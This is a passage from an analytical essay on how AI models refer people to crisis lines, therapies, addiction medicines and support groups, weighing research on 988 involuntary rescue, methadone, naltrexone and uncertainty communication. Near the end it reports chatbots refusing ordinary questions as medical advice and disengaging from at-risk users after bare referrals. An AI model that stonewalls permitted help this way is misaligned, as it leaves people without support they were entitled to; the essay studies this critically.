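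The results apply to people whom some doctors would hospitalize and others would release. Without hospitalization, about 1.1% of them would have died by suicide or drug overdose within three months. Hospitalization raised this to about 2.1%, and raised the share charged with a violent crime from 3.3% to 5.9%. It also lowered earnings and led more people to use homeless shelters, so lost jobs and homes may partly explain these increases.

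About 43% of the people evaluated were judgment-call cases. Hospitalization may well help people whom every doctor would admit, but the study can't measure its effect on them. The sample included only adults under 65 whom doctors were evaluating for the first time, and the county's hospitalization rate was high, at 78%. Relatives, police officers and medical staff had referred most of them, and the study has no separate results for crisis-line callers. The researchers replied to a critic in the comments on *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), a summary on the New York Federal Reserve's blog, Liberty Street Economics, and agreed that effects almost certainly vary from one programme to another.

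The study also compares hospitalization with release after an evaluation, so it doesn't show whether sending an ambulance to someone in the middle of a suicide attempt does more harm than good.

### A calculation for 10,000 callers

We can roughly estimate how large this harm might be among crisis-line callers if we assume that each person calls once and that the results from Allegheny County apply to these callers, which nobody has tested.

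| Assumption | Number out of 10,000 callers |
|---|---|
| Counsellors send help without consent on 0.8% of calls | 80 |
| Responders find all of these people and take them for evaluation | 80 |
| 43% are judgment-call cases | 34 |
| Doctors hospitalize 78% of those cases | 27 |
| Hospitalization raises each person's risk of death by 1.0 percentage point | 0.27 extra deaths |

This comes to about one extra death within three months for every 37,000 callers. The second assumption is certainly too high, because responders fail to find some people and leave others at home. The calculation also assumes that hospitalization neither helps nor harms the people every doctor would admit.

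It leaves out the lives that rescues save. If involuntary rescue prevented one death for every 300 people rescued, it would cancel out the extra deaths. That seems possible, since some of these people have already begun an attempt, but nobody has measured how many deaths rescue prevents.

The calculation also leaves out people who never call because they are afraid of being rescued. If there were 1,000 of them for every 10,000 callers, and calling would have prevented one death per 2,000 people, then their not calling would lead to 0.5 deaths per 10,000 callers, nearly twice the harm in the table. Both figures are invented, but they show that fear of rescue could do more harm than the hospitalizations themselves.

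### What people know and fear

Estimates of how many Americans know about 988 depend heavily on the question. *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* cites a survey from April 2023 in which 18% of adults had heard of it, and another two months later in which 42% said they had after reading a description of it. By June 2026, 74% had at least heard of 988, according to NAMI/Ipsos, but only 29% said they were familiar with it.

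Many people who know about 988 are wary of it. In early 2024, Ueda, Heflin and colleagues surveyed 1,894 adults aged 18 to 50 for *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* (2025). After reading a short description of 988, 72% said they would be likely to use it, but 87% had at least one concern. About half worried about being charged for services, half about the police, and 48% about being forced to go to hospital. The researchers deliberately recruited more people from racial minorities and didn't weight the results, so these percentages don't describe the country as a whole.

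Among people who had recently thought about suicide, 58% said they would be likely to use 988, compared with 74% of other respondents. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for depression, age and other characteristics. The people an assistant is most likely to refer to 988 may therefore be among the least willing to use it.

*Why Aren't More People Calling 988 for Mental Health Crises?* (2025), a policy brief by Ueda and colleagues, describes many of these concerns as misconceptions, which is only partly fair. The call is free, but an ambulance or a hospital stay afterwards may not be. Police do sometimes come, so people who fear this are mistaken only if they think it is common. An assistant that called the fear a myth to reassure them would misinform them.

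In the NAMI/Ipsos poll, 52% of all adults were concerned that 988 might send law enforcement. The figure was 69% among LGBTQ+ people, although only 166 of them took part.

LGBTQ+ people under 25 also used to have their own option on 988, which connected them to counsellors with specialized training. It began in September 2022 and received 69,571 contacts in June 2025, about 8% of 988's total. The government ended it on 17 July 2025. SAMHSA told GAO that the service had used up its funding. Congress has since restored the money, and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that "we are working on getting it up now."

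LGBTQ+ young people could still use the general 988 line after its "press 3" option for them closed. But an assistant could keep recommending that option, as it could with NEDA's closed helpline, so it should check whether the option has returned before telling a teenager to press 3.

### "Will they send the police?"

Someone who asks this question may be deciding whether to call. "No, it's confidential" is false, and "yes, they can" is true but makes a rare event sound likely. A better answer would be:

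"988 counsellors usually don't send emergency services, which can include police. In the best figures available, they did on about 2 in 100 calls, and in about half of those the caller hadn't agreed to it. They're much more likely to send someone if they think you're about to hurt yourself, but they're supposed to try to agree with you on another way to keep you safe first. You can ask about this when you call. Are you in danger right now?"

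The sentence about immediate danger is the hardest to include, because it could lead someone to hide how bad things are. But leaving it out would be worse, because a person who has just said they plan to die tonight would take "1 in 100" as their own chance, when it may be closer to 1 in 4. The assistant should not advise anyone to conceal suicidal thoughts, since the counsellor can't help with a danger they don't know about. It can explain that a plan for staying safe might mean having a friend stay the night or going to hospital with someone they trust.

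If the person still doesn't want to call, the assistant can help them contact that friend now. These figures apply only to the United States, so if the person lives elsewhere, the assistant should look up the local line's policy or say it doesn't know.

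## Disputed therapies and medicines

Official bodies recommend crisis lines although nobody knows how many lives they save. Recommendations for therapies and medicines can fail to match the research in other ways. For example, one routine treatment turned out not to work, and some effective medicines reach only a small share of the people who could take them.

### Talking therapies for depression

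Assistants asked about therapy for depression will often mention cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which a therapist helps people change habits of thinking and behaviour that keep them depressed. *Cognitive behavior therapy vs. control conditions, other psychotherapies, pharmacotherapies and combined treatment* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2023) pooled 409 trials with 52,702 patients and found that CBT works across ages, formats and settings. CBT did about as well as medication in the short term and better in the longer term, but it was not clearly better than other talking therapies.

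Researchers have argued for decades about whether all established psychotherapies work equally well, a claim known as the "dodo bird verdict" after the character in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* who declares that everybody has won the race. According to *Comparing Bona Fide Psychotherapies of Depression in Adults with Two Meta-Analytical Approaches*, some pooled analyses favoured cognitive therapy, others favoured interpersonal therapy, which concentrates on relationships, and others found no difference. The results depend partly on which comparisons analysts include. Some trials include a minimal therapy that nobody expects to work well, and outperforming it doesn't show that a therapy can outperform a credible alternative. Some analysts therefore include only "bona fide" therapies, which have a clear rationale and which therapists intend to work.

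For many pairs of therapies, few trials have compared the two directly. Researchers can use a network meta-analysis to add indirect comparisons. Suppose that in one set of trials, therapy A reduces symptoms by 0.7 standard deviations more than usual care, and in another set, therapy B reduces them by 0.5 more. Subtracting gives A an advantage of 0.2, even if no trial compared A with B. This advantage is small: a random patient given A would do better than a random patient given B only about 56% of the time. The subtraction is fair only if the two sets of trials had similar patients and similar usual care.

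When researchers compared individual therapies for depression this way, the advantage over usual care ranged from 0.32 for non-directive supportive counselling, in which the therapist mainly listens, to 0.81 for life-review therapy, in which people look back over their lives. Only supportive counselling differed significantly from the rest, and it did worse. The others may still differ a little, since a trial needs about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.2, and few therapies have been studied enough to make up for small trials. CBT appeared in 55% of the trials in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, and no other therapy appeared in more than 9%, so CBT's reputation comes partly from how often researchers have studied it.

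One explanation for the similar results is that features common to all therapies produce most of the benefit. *Does Disclosure About the Common Factors Affect Laypersons' Opinions* lists the therapist's empathy and warmth, a good working relationship, and the expectation of both patient and therapist that the treatment will help. *The cultural change narrative as a core component of therapeutic change* reports that the working relationship predicts recovery more reliably than anything else and explains about 7.5% of the variation in outcomes. If relationship and outcome scores follow a bell curve, about 59% of patients with a better-than-average relationship would have a better-than-average outcome, compared with 41% of other patients.

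That figure isn't conclusive, because patients who are already recovering may find it easier to get on with their therapist. A feature that every therapist provided equally could also produce a large benefit without explaining any of the variation. The weak results for supportive counselling suggest that empathy isn't enough, but researchers have often used this therapy as a comparison they expected to do worse, and may have delivered it half-heartedly. Similar averages could also hide differences between people. If half of all patients recovered only with CBT and the other half only with interpersonal therapy, the two would have the same average results in trials, but each patient's recovery would depend on getting the right one.

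An assistant that defers to guidelines and suggests CBT is giving good advice, but it has no good grounds for calling CBT the most effective therapy. On the evidence view, it should add that several others seem to work about as well. The options view is at its most persuasive here, because people may reasonably choose a therapy based on the waiting time, the cost, or whether they want to talk about their thoughts or their marriage. The assistant still shouldn't list supportive counselling as an equal, although someone who can get nothing else would probably do better with it than without it.

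### Debriefing after trauma

In the 1980s and 1990s, employers, hospitals and emergency services often offered debriefing to people who had just been through an accident, a fire or an attack. In a single session, usually within days, a counsellor talked with them about what had happened and how they felt about it, and explained what symptoms to expect. Debriefing was meant to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and many people who attended said it had helped.

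Researchers then ran randomized trials. Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues (1997) assigned 133 people with burns to a debriefing or to no session. Among those followed up thirteen months later, 26% of the debriefed group had PTSD, compared with 9% of the others. By chance, the debriefed group had worse burns and more initial distress, which may explain part of the difference. Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs (2000) followed road accident victims for three years. Among those with the worst initial symptoms, people who had no debriefing mostly recovered, while those who had one remained distressed.

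The Cochrane review by Rose, Bisson, Churchill and Wessely (2002) found that single debriefing sessions with individuals neither prevented PTSD nor reduced distress, and recommended ending compulsory debriefing. British guidelines now advise clinicians against offering it. Nobody is sure why debriefing might do harm, but making people relive an event once, without time to work through it, may fix the memory more firmly.

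The participants' gratitude is easier to explain, because most people recover from a traumatic event without treatment, and many who had attended a session would credit it for their recovery.

Defenders of debriefing object that its inventor, Jeffrey Mitchell, designed it for groups of emergency workers as part of a longer programme, whereas the trials mostly tested single sessions with injured patients. Saitz similarly complained that trials of twelve-step facilitation didn't test AA. The objection to the debriefing trials is a fair reason to doubt that they settle the question for fire crews, but it gives no reason to think that group debriefing works.

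An assistant in 1995 that followed institutional consensus would have recommended debriefing. One that took the options view might have done no better, because it would probably have drawn its list from the same consensus. One that took the evidence view would have had to say that hardly anyone had tested the practice. Deference gives the right answer today because the guidelines have changed, so this history counts against deference mainly in the years before that change.

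Someone who asks for help the day after a car crash doesn't need a formal debriefing. The assistant can suggest practical help and time with people they trust, and advise them to see a doctor if nightmares or flashbacks last more than a few weeks. It shouldn't tell them to avoid talking about the crash, because the trials of debriefing tested a structured session rather than a conversation with a friend.

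### Methadone and buprenorphine

Methadone and buprenorphine are opioids, but they act more slowly and steadily than heroin or fentanyl. A regular dose prevents withdrawal and reduces craving, so people can stop using street drugs. Doctors call this opioid agonist treatment, and many patients stay on it for years.

*Association of opioid agonist treatment with all-cause mortality* (Santo, Clark and colleagues, 2021) combined 36 cohort studies of 749,634 people. The death rate during treatment was 47% of the rate outside it (confidence interval 42% to 53%). For drug-related deaths, it was 41%.

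Selection bias could account for some of this. People whose lives are becoming unstable may drop out of treatment and then die of causes that no medicine would have prevented. Cancer deaths provide a rough check, since methadone presumably doesn't prevent them. The cancer death rate was 28% lower during treatment. If that whole difference is due to selection, and selection affects drug-related deaths by the same proportion, the drug-related death rate would still be 43% lower during treatment after adjusting for it (0.41 ÷ 0.72 = 0.57).

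In the first four weeks on methadone, the death rate was about double the rate later in treatment, which is one reason starting it requires close medical supervision. In the four weeks after people stopped treatment, the death rate was about six times as high as during treatment. Their tolerance falls, so a dose of heroin they once survived can kill them. Some may also have stopped because they had already relapsed. NYU Langone Health describes research in which medication gave people no protection against fatal overdose once they left treatment.

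Detoxification and residential rehabilitation without long-term medication look much worse than treatment with methadone or buprenorphine. In *Receipt of Opioid Use Disorder Treatments Prior to Fatal Overdoses*, Heimer, Black and colleagues matched opioid deaths in Connecticut in 2017 to the treatment people had received in the previous six months. About 6 in every 1,000 people who had received methadone died, compared with about 10 in 1,000 who had received no treatment and 17 in 1,000 who had been treated without medication. Buprenorphine reduced the risk by 34% compared with no treatment.

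Some of these comparisons depend on uncertain estimates. Heimer and colleagues estimated the number of untreated people from surveys, and the number of buprenorphine patients from the weight of the drug that pharmacies sold. They describe the second estimate as an upper bound, and if the true number was a third lower, buprenorphine's apparent benefit would disappear. The contrast between methadone and treatment without medication doesn't depend on either estimate, but it may partly reflect differences between the patients who received each. Among the people who died, those who had been in treatment without medication were about twice as likely as the others to have been in jail or prison in the previous year.

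A lower death rate during counselling in Australia doesn't show that a heroin user could safely swap methadone for counselling. *Mortality during and after specialist alcohol and other drug treatment* reports that people with opioid problems in New South Wales died at a rate of 0.43 per 100 person-years during counselling and 0.84 during opioid agonist treatment. But only eight people died during counselling, so the true rate could be as low as 0.19 or as high as 0.85. People in counselling may also have had milder problems.

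Many people at the highest risk of overdose receive no addiction treatment. Boston University's *Among People Admitted for an Overdose, Opioid Agonist Treatment is Associated With* (2025) describes a study of 4,089 people who went to hospital in Connecticut after surviving an opioid overdose, 56% of whom received no addiction treatment in the following year. This Week in Addiction Medicine (2025) reports that, in the same study, the rate of further overdoses was 59% lower with methadone and 28% lower with buprenorphine, after adjustment for other differences.

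### Where Narcotics Anonymous stands

A person with an opioid problem who asks for a support group will probably hear about Narcotics Anonymous (NA). NA's attitude to methadone and buprenorphine, which are used to treat opioid addiction, is more complicated than its critics or supporters tend to suggest. The Carlat Report, a newsletter for psychiatrists, describes an earlier NA position that members taking either medicine shouldn't lead meetings, sponsor newcomers or even share their experiences. Alcoholics Anonymous takes no official position on these medicines.

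In a pamphlet for doctors, Narcotics Anonymous (NA, 2026) states that it has no opinion on medical treatment and that anyone with a drug problem may attend, but it also calls itself a programme of complete abstinence. Each group decides whether people on medication may speak or take on roles, and some restrict this. NA suggests that it may be compatible with medical treatment for people who "have a desire to become clean one day".

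The pamphlet also tells of a man who came to NA while on a drug-replacement programme and feared what would happen if he quit methadone. He attended every day for ten months and "finally" got clean. The story treats giving up methadone as the happy ending. A listener who copied him without medical help would be in the most danger in the weeks after the last dose.

Narcotics Anonymous (NA) acknowledges in its *2026 CAR PPT Script* (2025), a presentation for members, that it has no consensus on whether someone taking medication for addiction is "clean". The script reports that professionals hesitate to refer patients because some have met with hostility, and that some members were advised not to mention their prescriptions. NA's *WSC 2026 Summary of Decisions* (2026) records that delegates then approved a project on helping members who take these medicines, by 129 votes to 11, but chose a different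 subject, disruptive and predatory behaviour, for the next new pamphlet.

Narcotics Anonymous (NA) can still be a reasonable referral. It offers company and support that a methadone clinic may not, and it advises people who take medication to try several meetings, since some are more welcoming than others. An assistant that suggests NA to someone with an opioid problem should also mention methadone and buprenorphine. It should add that some groups restrict participation by people who take these medications, and that nobody should stop a prescription because of what they hear at a meeting.

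The deference view and the evidence view agree here, provided the assistant defers to a medical authority. *Mortality and Causes of Death* calls opioid agonist treatment the standard of care. NA is well known, but it isn't a medical authority and doesn't claim to be one.

An unranked list, however, could lead to deaths. *Methadone vs Buprenorphine-Naloxone in Opioid Overdose Survivors* cites an estimate that 8.6% of people who survive an opioid overdose die within a year. Suppose medication halves this risk and an abstinence programme leaves it unchanged. Among 1,000 survivors, about 65 would die within a year if an unranked list led half to choose each option. If the assistant explained the difference and 80% chose medication, about 52 would die, so the list's false balance would have led to about 13 more deaths. People may still prefer abstinence, and an assistant should respect that, but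 they need to know about the difference in risk to weigh it.

### Medicines for alcohol problems

Doctors can prescribe several medicines to people who want to stop drinking or drink less. Naltrexone blocks some of alcohol's rewarding effects, and acamprosate is thought to calm a brain that has adapted to heavy drinking. *Pharmacotherapy for Alcohol Use Disorder* (McPheeters, O'Connor and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 118 trials with 20,976 participants and found that these two had the best evidence. The table gives the number needed to treat for each medicine, compared with a placebo.

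| Medicine | Outcome avoided | Number needed to treat | 95% confidence interval | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acamprosate | Any drinking | 11 | 1 to 32 | 6,380 |
| Oral naltrexone, 50 mg a day | Any drinking | 18 | 4 to 32 | 2,347 |
| Oral naltrexone, 50 mg a day | Heavy drinking | 11 | 5 to 41 | 2,875 |

For acamprosate, a risk ratio of 0.88 for any drinking and a number needed to treat of 11 imply that about 67 in 100 people drank again on the medicine, compared with about 76 in 100 on a placebo. Acamprosate made no difference to heavy drinking, so naltrexone may suit someone who mainly wants to avoid binges, although trials that compared the two directly found no significant difference.

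These figures aren't directly comparable with the 14 for twelve-step facilitation, because the medicines were tested against a placebo and twelve-step facilitation was tested against other active treatments. In 100 of the 118 medication trials, participants also received counselling or another form of support. Someone can take naltrexone and go to AA, so an assistant needn't present them as an either-or choice.

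The evidence has gaps. Most trials required people to stop drinking for at least a few days before taking the first pill, and most participants probably had moderate or severe problems. Most of the American trials of acamprosate found no significant benefit, perhaps because they recruited through advertisements, whereas trials elsewhere often recruited patients who had just gone through withdrawal in hospital. McPheeters and colleagues also found too little evidence to tell whether the medicines reduce deaths.

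Disulfiram, an older medicine that makes people ill if they drink alcohol, did no better than a placebo in three trials. These results may understate its value, because people on the placebo in a blind trial also fear that a drink will make them sick, so the comparison can't measure deterrence.

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends medicines including acamprosate and naltrexone, according to *The Effect of Minimum Unit Pricing for Alcohol on Prescriptions for Treatment*. Weimer goes further in *Acamprosate and Oral Naltrexone Are Effective—but Underutilized—Medications*, arguing that doctors should offer one of the two to every patient with alcohol use disorder who can safely take it.

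Few people with alcohol use disorder receive medication for it. McPheeters and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.9% of Americans with the disorder, or 265,000 out of 29.5 million, did in 2021. In Australia the share is about 2.9%, according to *Alcohol pharmacotherapy dispensing trends in Australia between 2006 and 2023*. Both figures are percentages of everyone with the disorder, including many people who have never seen a doctor about their drinking or don't want treatment. But even among British patients diagnosed with alcohol dependence, only around 11% received medication.

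Everyday advice about drinking also tends to leave out the medicines, as ChatGPT did when Decker's team asked it about treatment. An assistant that suggests only AA is following custom, though it may appear to be deferring to consensus. Deferring to consensus would lead it to mention naltrexone and acamprosate. The evidence view leads to the same answer, as does the options view if the list extends beyond support groups.

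The assistant should leave the choice of medicine to a doctor. Acamprosate is unsafe for people with severe kidney disease, and naltrexone for people with acute hepatitis or liver failure. Naltrexone can also cause severe withdrawal in someone who depends on opioids, so a person on methadone needs to know this even if they ask only about drinking. The common side effects are milder, mainly diarrhoea with acamprosate and nausea with naltrexone.

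### The danger of stopping suddenly

Alcohol slows the brain, and after months of heavy daily drinking the brain compensates by becoming more excitable. If the drinker suddenly stops, the excitability remains. Shaking, sweating and anxiety can begin within hours, and seizures usually come in the first two days. Some people develop delirium tremens two to four days after their last drink, with confusion, hallucinations and a racing heart, and it can kill them. Most people who stop drinking don't have symptoms this severe, but those who have had seizures or delirium before are at much higher risk.

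Doctors can treat alcohol withdrawal, usually with benzodiazepines, which calm the brain while it readjusts. AA, SMART Recovery and therapists can't do this. Naltrexone and acamprosate don't prevent withdrawal seizures either, so someone prescribed either drug shouldn't assume that it makes it safe to stop drinking.

Someone who has tried to stop drinking three times this year may have gone through withdrawal each time, and repeated withdrawals may make later ones worse. Before suggesting a support group, an assistant should ask how much they drink and what happened when they stopped before. If they drink heavily every day, or shake in the morning until they have a drink, they should talk to a doctor before cutting down sharply. If they have already stopped and are confused, hallucinating or having seizures, they or someone with them should call an ambulance.

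## What telling people about the doubts does

An assistant should warn people about withdrawal seizures even if the warning puts a few of them off quitting that week. It is less obvious that it should mention doubts about whether AA works, because people who hear them may choose a service that suits them better or may not seek help at all. Researchers have studied parts of this question, mostly by showing people statistics on other subjects.

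### Numbers and vague warnings

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. They ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague statement. The vague statement lowered trust nearly five times as much as the range did, although it gave less information.

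*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment with 10,519 people in 12 countries. The text said that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care for COVID-19, and the range was 10% to 34%. The table compares the results with the pooled results of the four earlier online experiments. It gives each fall in trust in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

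| Study | Wording | Fall in trust in the number | Fall in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues | Range | 0.15 | No clear change |
| van der Bles and colleagues | Vague statement | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues | Range | 0.11 | No clear change |
| Kerr and colleagues | Vague statement | 0.19 | 0.09 |

If trust falls by 0.55, a random reader of the bare estimate would have more trust than a random reader of the vague statement about 65% of the time. If it falls by 0.15, the figure is 54%, where 50% would mean no difference.

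Some softer wording had no effect because readers didn't notice it. When van der Bles and colleagues added "estimated" before a number, people thought the number no less certain, so an assistant that writes "AA is estimated to help" hasn't told readers about any doubt. BBC readers did notice a range around the unemployment rate, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as readers who saw no range.

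People should rely less on a shaky figure, so a drop in their trust in a number isn't always a loss. A drop in their trust in the adviser would be worse. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. However, most of the studies used invented communicators, and people may react differently to an assistant they talk to regularly.

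An assistant's doubts about AA would also be different in kind, concerning gaps in the research and disagreement among experts more than the margin of error around a figure. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and examined these kinds of doubt separately. Admitting gaps in knowledge made a message slightly more credible (0.09 standard deviations), while reporting disagreement among experts made attitudes slightly less favourable (0.12 standard deviations). Both effects are tiny, but "nobody has tested this directly" may be a better choice than "experts disagree" when both are true.

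People's existing opinions might change how they react to uncertainty. In van der Bles and colleagues' experiment on migration statistics, people for and against immigration responded to it in the same way. But Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, proposed that stating uncertainty reduces trust more when the evidence agrees with what someone already believes. If so, a woman whose father got sober in AA may be put off by a caveat attached to good news about AA.

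### Saying that the evidence is weak

Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) ran the experiments closest to an assistant's problem, reported in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*. They showed 2,140 Americans a graphic on how far eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. Every version gave the same figures for effectiveness, but some described the quality of the evidence as "low", some as "high", and some didn't mention it.

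People who saw "low" trusted the information 0.25 standard deviations less than people who saw no label, and thought eye protection 0.19 standard deviations less effective. People who saw "high" reacted much like those who saw no label, so readers who are told nothing about quality seem to assume that it is good. This supports the argument that an assistant can mislead by saying only "try AA", although the effect may be weaker for a two-word suggestion, which probably looks less scientific than a graphic full of percentages.

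The label may also have affected what people planned to do. In one of the two trials, intentions to wear eye protection averaged 3.47 out of 7 with the "low" label and 3.85 with the "high" one, a difference of 0.18 standard deviations. The other trial found no significant fall. Neither trial measured whether people later wore eye protection.

Even if the fall is real, it isn't clearly a mistake. Someone who learns that the evidence for an expensive or risky treatment is weak has a good reason to hesitate. But hesitating could be a poor decision when the option is a free meeting, where the main risk is usually a wasted evening. An assistant that mentions the weak evidence for such a meeting should therefore also mention how little people risk by trying it.

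Wording affects understanding too. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) tested summaries of a study on whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. Among readers given an explanation in everyday language, 37% of the Americans and 53% of the Norwegians correctly understood how uncertain the benefit was, compared with 21% and 42% of those given no explanation. The official phrases of the GRADE system helped in the United States (33%) but not in Norway (42%). When the summary gave a margin of error, only 21% to 36% of readers in each group interpreted it correctly.

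Numbers therefore protect trust better than vague words, but most people misread them in their usual technical form. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* recommends putting words and numbers together, and showing people what research hasn't yet covered. For the trials of twelve-step facilitation, an assistant could write, "About 7 more people in 100 stayed completely sober than with other counselling, though the real difference could be as small as 1 or as large as 15."

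### Whether doubt weakens hope

Some researchers think that all therapies work largely through features they share, including the expectation of getting better. If they are right, an assistant that casts doubt on a group could make the group less effective, even for people who still go.

Expectation can change how people feel, and many report less pain after taking a dummy pill. It is harder to show that hope keeps people sober. Patients who expect a therapy to help tend to do better, but people with milder problems and more support also have more reason to be hopeful.

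Schneider and colleagues found that perceived effectiveness fell by 0.19 standard deviations, which gives a rough idea of how much a stated doubt lowers expectations. It doesn't show that anything worked less well, because goggles block droplets whatever their wearer believes. To estimate the effect on a recovery group, we have to make up a number for how much hope affects sobriety. If a drop of one standard deviation in hope lowered the chance of being sober after a year by 10 percentage points, a drop of 0.19 would lower it by about 2 points. That would be a serious loss for a group whose whole benefit was 7 points, but the true figure could easily be close to zero.

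Exaggerating a treatment's benefits is also risky. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment by Batteux and colleagues in which people learned that COVID-19 vaccines worked less well than an earlier message had stated. Their trust in a government representative fell less if the earlier message had admitted uncertainty. If an assistant tells a man that AA works for everyone who sticks with it, and he relapses in his second month, he may decide that the assistant misled him or that he is beyond help.

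Some people also view candour favourably. In *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, viewers watched videos of a doctor who expressed more or less uncertainty about a diagnosis. Some thought he was more honest for admitting it, while a few thought he lacked confidence.

An assistant can be hopeful about a person's recovery without overstating the case for one service. Under the first aid guidelines that Benson and colleagues drew on, helpers should give people hope of recovering. There are grounds for this hope, since in the recent comparison of AA and SMART Recovery, people cut their heavy drinking substantially whether they chose one group, both or neither.

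### Whether people do better with the treatment they prefer

If doubts about one service lead people to choose another they like more, that could itself help them. *The impact of patient choice on uptake, adherence, and outcomes* (Johnson, Radunz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of 7,055 people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. The choice was usually between antidepressants and therapy, or two kinds of therapy.

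In the pooled studies of depression, people who chose their treatment or got the one they preferred improved slightly more than the rest, by 0.17 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.27). The effect on dropout was clearer. Across all three conditions, people without a choice or a match had 1.46 times the odds of dropping out (1.17 to 1.83). If 20 in 100 people drop out of a treatment they chose or preferred, about 27 in 100 would drop out of one they neither chose nor preferred.

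An earlier meta-analysis by Swift and colleagues (2018) found larger effects, which Johnson and colleagues report as an improvement of 0.28 standard deviations and an odds ratio of 1.79 for dropout. But the improvement was smaller for people with substance use problems than for those with depression or anxiety, so these figures are probably too optimistic for someone choosing between AA and SMART Recovery. A third meta-analysis found less dropout but no better results.

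The usual design of these studies can also exaggerate the value of choice. Researchers ask people which treatment they prefer and then assign everyone at random, so only some get it. Those who don't may make less effort, which makes the results of those who do look better. A stricter design first assigns people at random to choose their treatment or not, and then assigns the second group to a treatment at random. Of seven such trials that measured depression, three found that choice helped and four found no effect.

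These trials compare having a choice with having none. Someone who asks an assistant for help can ignore its suggestion, so even an assistant that names only AA leaves them some choice, though they may not know the alternatives. The research is a reason to describe those alternatives, but it doesn't show that an unranked list works better than a recommendation followed by two other options.

### How the referral is delivered

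How an assistant delivers a recommendation matters, as well as what it recommends. Saitz describes a trial of 307 people that compared a standard referral to AA with more intensive encouragement to attend. People who received the extra encouragement were 1.3 times as likely to be abstinent. If 30 in 100 were abstinent after a standard referral, for example, 39 in 100 would be after the intensive one. In two other trials, with 659 people in total, counselling that covered AA more intensively produced 1.2 times as much abstinence as a lighter version. The true effects may be smaller because such trials are at risk of bias.

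An assistant that ends its answer with "consider AA" is giving something like the standard referral. It could also find a meeting for that evening, explain what happens there and whether newcomers have to speak, help the person write to a friend who might come along, and ask about it next time. It is unknown whether this works as well when software does it. People may worry less about disappointing a chatbot than a counsellor they will see again.

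A referral can also feel like a dismissal. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people and interviewed ten mental health professionals and six users about conversations in which a chatbot declined to engage or sent the user elsewhere. One clinician thought a bare crisis number could make people feel that "the AI is hanging up on them".

A user had a similar experience after an ordinary remark that one drink now made him tired, though a couple hadn't when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He already knew he could see a doctor, and found the reply infantilizing. Another user was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided it had been right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, which made the advice easier to follow.

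In the survey, people rated the long-term effects of such refusals more favourably (4.07 out of 7) than the immediate effects (3.49). Annoyance at a referral is therefore weak evidence that it did harm. The sample was small and self-selected, and most of the scenarios participants rated came from online complaints. The clinicians objected to chatbots ending the conversation after the referral, but they generally still wanted chatbots to refer people in crisis to human help, because they considered a chatbot's own support too unpredictable.

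At least one model has tended to do something similar. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) had 43 therapists and trainees play fictional clients and rate 829 answers from the open model OLMo-2-32b. The model became less likely to invite further conversation as a client revealed more risk factors for suicide. Current assistants are much more capable and may behave differently, but developers should check.

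Length is a problem too. The answers that Benson and colleagues collected averaged 358 words, from 145 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 808 for Gemma-3-12B, and many were dense lists of suggestions. The first aid guidelines advise helpers not to overwhelm people with information, and depression and anxiety can make it hard to concentrate. This doesn't count against the evidence view in particular, because an honest summary of the research on AA fits into about 80 words. An assistant can make room for that summary by leaving out advice such as drinking water or keeping a journal.

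None of these three studies tracked whether people made a call or went to a meeting after an assistant referred them. Benson and colleagues wrote their own prompts, Judd and colleagues used role play, and Tang and colleagues asked people what they remembered and thought. The referral counts that California will require from 2027 won't show who took the advice either.

### A break-even calculation

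Nobody has measured the whole chain, so it helps to work out how bad the discouragement would have to be. The benefit of a referral equals the share of people who attend multiplied by the gain per attender. The numbers below are invented unless they come from a named study.

Suppose an assistant names only AA, and 40 in 100 people go. Going raises each person's chance of being sober a year later by 10 percentage points, so the referral produces 4 extra sober people per 100 (40 × 0.10). A second assistant explains the evidence and the alternatives, so those who attend a group choose one that suits them better, and the gain rises to 12 points. This assistant does as much good as the first if about 33 in 100 people attend (4 ÷ 0.12 = 33.3). It does more good if 36 attend (4.3 extra sober people) and less if 30 attend (3.6).

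| Gain per attender after a better match | Attendance needed to break even | Fall from 40 that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5 points | 38 in 100 | 2 |
| 11 points | 36 in 100 | 4 |
| 12 points | 33 in 100 | 7 |
| 15 points | 27 in 100 | 13 |

A slightly better match between person and group therefore justifies only a small drop in attendance. If the groups work about equally well for nearly everyone, as the surveys of AA and its secular rivals tentatively suggest, explaining their differences helps little and could easily do more harm than good by discouraging people from attending.

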